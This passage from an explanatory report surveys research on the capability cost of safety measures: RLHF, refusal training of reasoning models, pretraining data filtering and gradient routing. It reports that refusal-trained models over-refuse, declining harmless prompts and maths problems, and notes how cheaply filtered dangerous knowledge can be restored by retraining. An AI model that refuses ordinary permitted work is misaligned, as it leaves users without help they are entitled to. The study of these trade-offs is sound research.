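| DROP (reading with simple arithmetic) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the scores when Ouyang and colleagues also kept training the model on some of its pretraining text during RLHF. This undid most of the damage in these tests. It worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, RLHF had cut the DROP score from 27.53 to 13.08, and the added training raised it only to 15.23. On a smaller model, they tried raising the penalty on KL divergence to 100 times its normal value, but that didn't fully repair the losses either.

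These losses hardly mattered to OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. People who compared the two models' answers preferred InstructGPT's to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The RLHF run also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, who included Leike, still worried that a high tax would deter developers.

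A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported the opposite result for large models. The researchers trained models of various sizes both to help users and to turn down harmful requests. The small models got much worse at standard tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same when it contained some. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models forget less, and warned that experiments on small models alone could be misleading about large ones.

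Bai's result is more relevant to refusal training than InstructGPT's because, as Bai and colleagues point out, InstructGPT wasn't trained to be harmless. Its losses came from learning to follow instructions. Model size can't be the only reason the two results differ, since GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Bai's largest model and still lost ability. The choice of tests probably matters. InstructGPT's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, and Bai's main comparison didn't include any translation tests or the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP.

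In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) confirmed the tax in a small model. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the model further on those answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

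They then compared remedies, such as stopping early or penalising changes to the weights. These reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. The best compromise was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

new weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Training on old pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, worked less well than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of the text the model had originally learned from. Lin and colleagues got a better compromise by averaging different layers in different proportions, but some tax remained.

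### The experiment on reasoning models

Reasoning models made the issue urgent again, because training a model to reason can undo its earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had built it from an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct. The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.70% of 1,000 harmful test questions, while the reasoning model did so for 60.40%.

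Thinking at length seems to make a model more likely to give unsafe answers, even when its weights stay the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on and off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was small enough to be due to chance. So a developer who adds reasoning to a model has good reason to do more safety training afterwards.

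Huang and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning. They used two sets of about 1,000 examples each, and went through each set five times, changing all of the model's weights:

- DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, has the same short thought in every example, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain, which another team had made with a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, has long and varied reasoning that considers the request before refusing it.

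They measured reasoning with three tests: AIME24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition for school students), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). A separate moderation model judged whether answers to the harmful questions were harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
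| Qwen-32B-instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (before safety training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, and the model then scored worse on every test than the assistant it was built from. The run took ten minutes on eight processors. Training with SafeChain took about fifteen minutes and lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-instruct.

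The seven-point loss is less certain than the 31-point loss. AIME24 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The model solved 12 of them before training on SafeChain and 9 afterwards, and those three problems account for nearly half of the average loss. The GPQA and MATH500 scores also fell, so some of the loss is probably real. This contradicts the SafeChain paper, which reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

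One example in the paper, a request for "the f word" in Spanish, illustrates what the training did and how broad "harmful" is here. The original s1.1-32B writes more than 700 words of reasoning and finds the right answer. After SafeChain training, it still tries to answer but wrongly concludes that Spanish has no direct equivalent. After DirectRefusal training, it declines immediately.

Results from the other two models Huang and colleagues tested make their claim of an apparently unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning less convincing. DirectRefusal did lower both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points and greatly reduce their harmful answers. With SafeChain, however, DeepSeek-32B lost only about 1 point, from 55.56% to 54.55%, or two more wrong answers on GPQA's 198 questions, while its harmful answers fell from 50.70% to 42.10%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with the same data, and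 its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.50% to 30.50%.

LIMO-32B gained nothing, which suggests that safety and reasoning do not simply trade against each other. Huang and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that DeepSeek-32B lost little because SafeChain's text came from a related model and was already similar to DeepSeek-32B's own output. This fits the evidence on KL divergence and suggests that much of the tax comes from the choice of training text.

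### Whether developers face the same loss

The experiment shows that refusal training can badly damage a reasoning model. It's much weaker evidence that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic must accept similar damage, because the training differed in several ways from a developer's normal process.

In Huang's set-up, the model trained only on safety data for five passes. A developer can also include mathematics and code, so that training corrects any damage to those skills as it occurs. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which inspired Huang's set-up, describes a final round of reinforcement learning meant to improve both safety and reasoning.

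The thousand refusal examples were also probably more than the model needed. Xie and colleagues did similar training on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Its reasoning accuracy was 56.6% with 100 examples from DirectRefusal, but only 16.4% with 600. Ten examples were enough to raise its average score on three safety tests from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. However, the model then also refused about half or more of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

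Part of the drop in scores may come from over-refusal rather than weaker reasoning. Xie and colleagues noticed that their models kept repeating stock refusals from the training data, which they say explains why the models' responses to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's. A refusal to solve an equation counts as a wrong answer, even though the model may still know how to solve it.

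The training method matters too. Huang and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and a single reward for safe responses. The models' average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points respectively, far less than 31 points. Supervised training also caused fairly small losses in their experiments. Training on a safety dataset called STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by 4 points, while the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie's tests. The tests weren't identical, but a gap that large suggests that the safety tax depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

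Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a small safety tax, though. InstructGPT's largest losses in reading and translation appeared with RLHF, while supervised training alone did less harm. Huang's experiment can't substitute for measuring the tax directly in a frontier model, which would require a developer to train the same large model with and without refusals and keep everything else the same.

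### Methods that reduce the tax

If the tax comes from careless changes to the weights, more careful training should shrink it. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the null-space idea from unlearning to refusals. They ran 1,000 ordinary prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the activations. They then found the directions in which those activations hardly vary, and collected them as the columns of a table U. Before each step of reinforcement learning, they replaced the proposed weight change G with

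G × U × Uᵀ

This keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions. Niu and colleagues also proved that a small enough projected step still improves safety or leaves it unchanged.

Niu and colleagues presented the null-space method at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ability scores almost unchanged, with MMLU going from 71.71% to 71.74% and MATH from 74.80% to 75.05%. Harmful answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 13.83% to 0.50%. A rival method called W-DOOR matched that safety score but halved the MATH score to 37.15%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the null-space method lowered scores by about half a point on average across seven tests. The largest drop was 2.9 points, on a test of following instructions.

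When Ronchetti tried a similar projection for unlearning, it preserved dangerous knowledge as well as general ability in most of the models. Refusal training avoids this problem because it only has to change how the model responds. But in both cases, protecting general ability more strongly limits how much training can change the model. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary prompts from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined. They also tested the method only on two ordinary assistants that already refused most harmful requests, not on a reasoning model that had lost its earlier safety training, which is where Huang found the largest losses.

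Xie's team, which includes Huang, changed the training data instead. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the target model rewrite each safety example in its own words. A filter restores the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions. The team then trains the model as usual on the resulting examples.

Sun's method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. It starts with a short round of supervised training on 100 prompts. It then rewards the model for spotting harmful intent, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering safe alternatives. At each step the method calculates a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r. If the two conflict, so that their dot product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

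g_s − (g_s · g_r ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

For instance, if the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). The correction removes the part that worked against reasoning and keeps 80% of the gradient's length. It is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only the kinds of reasoning in the training problems.

The table shows how much of the lost score each method recovered. "Ordinary training" means supervised training on the original data for the refinement method, and GRPO with a single safety reward for SAVeR².

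| Method and model | Before | Ordinary training | Improved training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal data | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| Refinement, s1.1-7B, R1-ACT data | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| Refinement, s1.1-7B, STAR-1 data | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| Refinement, s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal data | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek 1.5B | 45.94 | 44.21 | 47.39 | all |
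| SAVeR², DeepSeek 7B | 65.50 | 61.75 | 64.82 | 82% |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek 14B | 73.35 | 72.49 | 73.84 | all |

Rewriting the training data helps most when the original data is crudest. With DirectRefusal, it recovered most of the loss, but the 7-billion-parameter model was still nine points below its original reasoning score, and its average safety score was three points lower than after ordinary training. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, which has carefully filtered reasoning. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't be the only cause of the safety tax.

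Xie and colleagues got an even better result by combining refinement with a low-rank method, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Average reasoning was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, which would mean there was no safety tax. However, the comparison run on unrewritten data had exactly the same scores as the untrained model on all three safety tests. Either that run had no effect or the results table contains an error, so the result needs repeating.

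The absolute scores are also less reliable than comparisons within a single paper. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 19.2% of MATH500, while Niu and colleagues report 74.80% for the same model on MATH, the larger collection from which those 500 problems come. Differences in how researchers prompt a model, limit the length of its output or extract its answers can evidently change a score by more than most of the taxes in the table.

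Latif's method, ESPG, needs very little data. In each round it makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses, and moves the weights towards the better copies. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

new weights = weights + α × (improvement direction) − α × λ × (weights − starting weights)

where α sets the step size and λ sets how strongly the starting point pulls. During training, a safety prompt encourages the model to produce some refusals, so that there is something to reward. With only 30 training requests, the method made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer while largely keeping its accuracy in mathematics. Latif and colleagues leave open whether this carries over to other models.

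SAVeR² has the widest test of the group. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.03% to 92.80% while average general ability fell by less than one point. However, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. The gradient correction made only a modest difference. Without it, the LiveCodeBench score was 32.53%, and the score on 500 mathematics problems was 90.60% instead of 93.06%. Sun and colleagues' phrase "eliminating the safety tax" is therefore too strong for that model.

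They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters put it far closer to a frontier developer's scale than any model Huang tested. On their main safety benchmark, the share of responses in which even the reasoning was safe rose from 37.98% to 72.99%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Because MMLU tests general knowledge, its score is weak evidence about the model's ability in mathematics or programming.

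## The case that filtering training data costs little

Unlearning and refusal training both alter a finished model and can damage its other abilities. Filtering removes dangerous text before training, so the model learns only from what remains and nobody has to undo anything afterwards. The safety tax should then consist of the cost of finding the dangerous text, plus any useful knowledge lost with it.

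Researchers can measure the safety tax by training models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Three such studies, published between August 2025 and January 2026, provide the strongest evidence that the tax is small.

### Building a filter

*Deep Ignorance* came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion contained a higher share of scientific papers and practice questions. The models shared one design but differed in how much weapons-related biology the team had filtered out of their training data.

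The filter begins with a list of keywords. A large language model picked technical terms out of 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, ranging from narrow ("filoviruses") to very broad ("bioinformatics"). Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including 91.58% of the web pages, stay in the training data without further checks.

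The list alone flags too many documents. In one test it found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data.

Developing and running both stages of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of the filtering computation went to writing artificial examples to train the classifier. A developer who reused the finished filter on the same amount of text would add only about 0.25% to the training computation. Pretraining was far more expensive, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all of the project's runs.

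### What the filtered models lost

The table shows percentage scores for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The team's "strong filter", which uses only the keyword list, removed 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
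| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Keyword list only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in the final stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Keyword list plus classifier throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |

Both biology tests use WMDP questions, and guessing would score 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so for the first column the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. For the second column, the model never saw the four options together, and the team checked which one it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on that version. They did better when they saw the options together, possibly because some clues remained in the wording.

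Filtering hardly changed general ability. Without LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered ones average between 58.3% and 59.2%. With LAMBADA included, two of the filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, but this is mostly due to their LAMBADA scores, which seem to be noisy. The unfiltered model scores 47.08% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.87% elsewhere in the same paper.

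The 1.7-point drop in MMLU under the strong filter is harder to dismiss. If every subject counted equally, the four subjects closest to the filter's target would each have had to lose about 24 points to explain the whole drop, so some of the loss is probably outside biology or is noise. The paper's claim of no net damage covers only abilities outside biology and is based on tests of general knowledge and common sense, none of which involved scientific work. The models were not trained as assistants and, according to the team, were weaker than other open models of their size.

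The comparison also assumes that a developer can replace the text it removes. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Repeating text works less well for a developer that already uses all the good text it can find. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove poor-quality text and finds that language models can do best with no filter, because large, thoroughly trained models gain something even from bad text. Dangerous biology papers are often good text, so a frontier developer might lose more by removing them than the comparison suggests.

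### Anthropic's 33% reduction

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models, drawing on a larger pool of documents so that both models in a pair trained on the same number.

They tried six kinds of classifier and judged them by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

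F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On artificial test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the job had 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers added it as a second step after the small model. The combined filter failed. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents were unlike real web pages. A high F1 score on artificial documents is therefore poor evidence that a filter works.

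The best filter, the small model alone, reduced harmful capability by "33% relative". The researchers measured accuracy on WMDP questions and subtracted the 25% that guessing would give:

share of capability kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model answered 30.8% of questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25%, so the 2.9-point drop is one-third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

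Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when the model knew little before filtering. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the relative reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points. For *Deep Ignorance*'s strong filter, the same formula gives a 42% reduction with the answer options shown and about 105% with them hidden. The second figure exceeds 100% because the filtered model scored slightly below chance. The percentage evidently depends on the question format as well as the filter.

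Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on MMLU, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisy, with gains at some filter settings and losses at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. That loss wasn't significant at the setting they highlight, but they had a range of settings to choose from, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

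### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must either keep or remove a whole document. If a 2,000-token article about a city's budget includes 60 tokens on how a hospital treated an outbreak, deleting the article wastes 1,940 harmless tokens, while keeping it lets the model learn from the 60. Models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

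Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a related field. They tried two methods. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This leaves gaps in sentences but suppresses more medical knowledge.

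Labelling single words is harder than labelling documents, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked out 600 features linked to medicine in an existing model and labelled a word as medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to adjacent words that triggered any of the features, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Finally, they used these labels to train a small classifier that reads text in both directions. Running it takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

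To compare the methods, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and filtered between 3% and 50% of the text. When both methods reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token removal produced the 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Even a 30-fold slowdown is equivalent to losing about 97% of the training compute.

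Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then the model gets worse at everything else too.

### The loss in neighbouring biology

On multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison with their own models and found a larger decline. The table gives results for their models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns show how much filtering raised the loss on correct exam answers, so higher is worse. The last column shows how much text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, it took for the filtered model to predict such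 papers as well as the unfiltered one.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering plus suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Either filter harmed biology about a third as much as medicine, and the ratio was nearly the same for both filters at each of the four model sizes tested. So token filtering was stronger but no more selective. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared filters of equal strength, but it makes token filtering's advantage less certain. The results were worse on research papers. In the smallest models, document filtering raised the loss about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much on biology abstracts as on medical papers.

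A medical filter is unusually broad. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of all the training text, and a filter for weapons-related virology would presumably remove much less other biology.

Filtering seems to do less damage to other abilities when the dangerous data is easy to identify. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins and their close relatives without guessing from keywords. In models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008, a negligible amount. As the models grew, filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations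 affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The lost ability was almost entirely in virology, which includes legitimate work such as vaccine design.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering's main advantage is that it survives retraining better than unlearning does, which matters most for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by retraining models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The same retraining did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own documents without accidentally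 removing the protection, although any user can still paste dangerous text into the prompt.

Filtering's resistance to reversal is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on one high-end processor and cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that extra training steps are cheap, but expects the text to be the real obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That obstacle disappears when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral sequences for less than $80.

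Medicine came back even faster in Glarou and Jaggi's test. After document filtering, their largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model on medical papers. That is far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, while WMDP questions require specific facts.

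Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make relearning harder. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most heavily medical documents. Relearning then took about twenty times as many tokens, and the model suffered little general damage. This is surprising, because gradient ascent can wreck a finished model. Perhaps the ordinary training between the steps keeps reinforcing useful predictions. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed for relearning are only 0.01% of what the model was pretrained on. The *Deep Ignorance* team instead added documents full of false biology to the final stage of training, which gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

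### Filtering in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models. In both cases, the unfiltered model kept improving on the target subject while the filtered one fell further behind. If this trend continued, filtering would work best in the largest models, which worry people most.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a less comforting account. They withheld the training signal for single skills, such as getting out of check in chess, from models of up to 7 billion parameters. For two of the skills, they could predict the effect of partial filtering with a simple formula:

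odds with a share f of the examples = f × odds with all of them + (1 − f) × odds with none

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The formula applies only if all three models are equally good at everything else. Suppose a model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time (odds of 9) and a model trained on none is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If a filter misses a tenth of the examples, the resulting model would have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125, so it would be right about 53% of the time. Removing nine-tenths of the examples would therefore lower accuracy only about half as much as removing all of them. For other skills, the researchers had to adjust the formula to fit the data.

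A model trained without examples of a skill usually still learns part of it from the rest of its training. A chess model that had never trained on replies to check still ranked the human player's actual move first among the legal replies 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It mostly lacked the rule that it had to deal with the check. When Marosi and Antal put the missing examples back, it learned the skill with less than 1% of the text that an untrained model needed, or between 3% and 7.5% including a short warm-up. The share shrank as models improved. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust caught up in the same way.

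So a filter may leave a larger gap in a better model and yet be easier to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their larger protein models learned faster per step but needed more data overall because they had much more to regain. The relative amount of retraining needed may depend on the subject, or on how experimenters scale the training data with the model.

None of these studies included a frontier-size model. The largest model with a reported size has about 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's may be larger, but Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility that a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, along with whether dangerous abilities can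 emerge from harmless text alone.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well for changing a model's behaviour than for removing facts. Maini and colleagues (2025) and another team removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* tested Maini and colleagues' models further and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant to retraining than the unfiltered ones.

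Their explanation is that a model's knowledge and its tendencies have different sources. The precise method for growing a particular virus appears in few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out. Rudeness needs no rare facts, because a model can insult someone with words that appear in thousands of harmless pages. Training on some abuse may also help a model recognise abuse and decline to produce it. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the available results.

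Rathi and Radford also trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Medical words were new to it, and unfamiliar words are easy to tell from familiar ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Combining document filtering with refusal training could therefore make a model refuse more ordinary requests. Filtered models were also worse at telling medical specialities apart, so a developer would struggle to allow questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious disease.

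This distinction is hard to apply to cybersecurity. Cyberattacks rely partly on specific facts but largely on general coding skill, which no developer wants to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that filtering may be unable to separate. The good results for biology may therefore not carry over to cybersecurity.

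### The censorship objection

Filters that remove virology from training data can also be used to remove history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who improve safety methods also improve the tools of censors. Keyword lists can remove particular events or names, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. They cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese companies filter politically "problematic" material out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They add that censorship can spread to developers who never intended it. Western models withhold more when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through the state's controls.

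No benchmark captures this drawback, which affects the public instead of the developer. Filtering is also a more thorough form of censorship than refusal training. When a model refuses, the user at least knows that it is withholding something, but a model trained without any text about an event may give no sign that anything is missing.

The objection is weaker when applied to filtering. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, filtering is the most expensive way to control a model because it requires pretraining the model again, and a government or company can get much of the same effect by changing a chatbot's hidden instructions. Chinese developers were also already filtering political material before the three studies appeared. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they want developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors. For dangerous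 knowledge, auditors are probably the only workable option, because a public archive of everything a filter removed would be a ready-made collection of weapons-related text. The *Deep Ignorance* team released their models and code but kept the removed documents private for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check exactly what the filter took out.

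## The case that dangerous knowledge can be kept in removable parts

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed gap in its knowledge. A vaccine laboratory that needs virology has to use the same model as everyone else, unless the developer pays to pretrain another model on the unfiltered text. Several newer methods try to avoid the cost of a second pretraining run. They train one model on all the text, including the dangerous text, but confine most of what it learns from the dangerous text to a designated part of its weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it for vetted users.

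Even if removable parts work perfectly, users without special access, such as students, would be no better off than with a filtered model, though a vetted virologist would lose little.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. After each prediction, backpropagation sends signals backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed controlling these signals. They multiply the signals on chosen paths by a number that depends on the passage, usually 0 or 1. A zero stops the passage from changing the weights behind that path. The forward calculation stays the same, so the whole model still contributes to the prediction.

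In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked every backward signal in most layers except the one through a single number that the layers pass along. They did this for no other word. Surprisingly, after training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Related material had collected in the same place without being labeled, an effect they call absorption.

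They also used routing to remove an ability. They added spare neurons to a small model and trained it from scratch on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They directed the learning from those stories into the spare neurons, then deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the woodland stories had labels, this worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training.

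### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the idea in December 2025. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text. Training then depends on the label:

- Text labelled as dangerous: the whole model makes the prediction, but only the set-aside weights change.
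- Text labelled as safe: the set-aside weights are temporarily zero, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text: training proceeds normally, and any weight can change.

At the end, the developer permanently zeroes the set-aside weights. The main difference from Cloud and colleagues' earlier method is that Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and then cancel the unwanted weight changes. The earlier method blocks the backward signals themselves, which also distorts what the remaining weights learn.

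Removing biology this way produced a compute penalty of 99% on biology, slightly more than either filter did. The penalty on general subjects was 5%, whereas filtering had slightly improved them. The method also substantially weakened the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the penalty was 38%, between the weak filter's 7% and the strict filter's 67%. The removal was hard to undo. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU unlearning.

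Even before the deletion, the version meant for vetted users had a penalty of 85% on biology, so a biologist with full access would have gained very little. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by setting aside more neurons and letting biology text change some of the shared weights. With these changes, the penalty after deletion was 88%. A developer therefore has to choose between a more knowledgeable full version and a more thorough removal.

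### Why missed documents do less harm

When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. If developers set aside some weights for dangerous knowledge, the model still trains normally on a missed document, but much of what it learns ends up in those removable weights.

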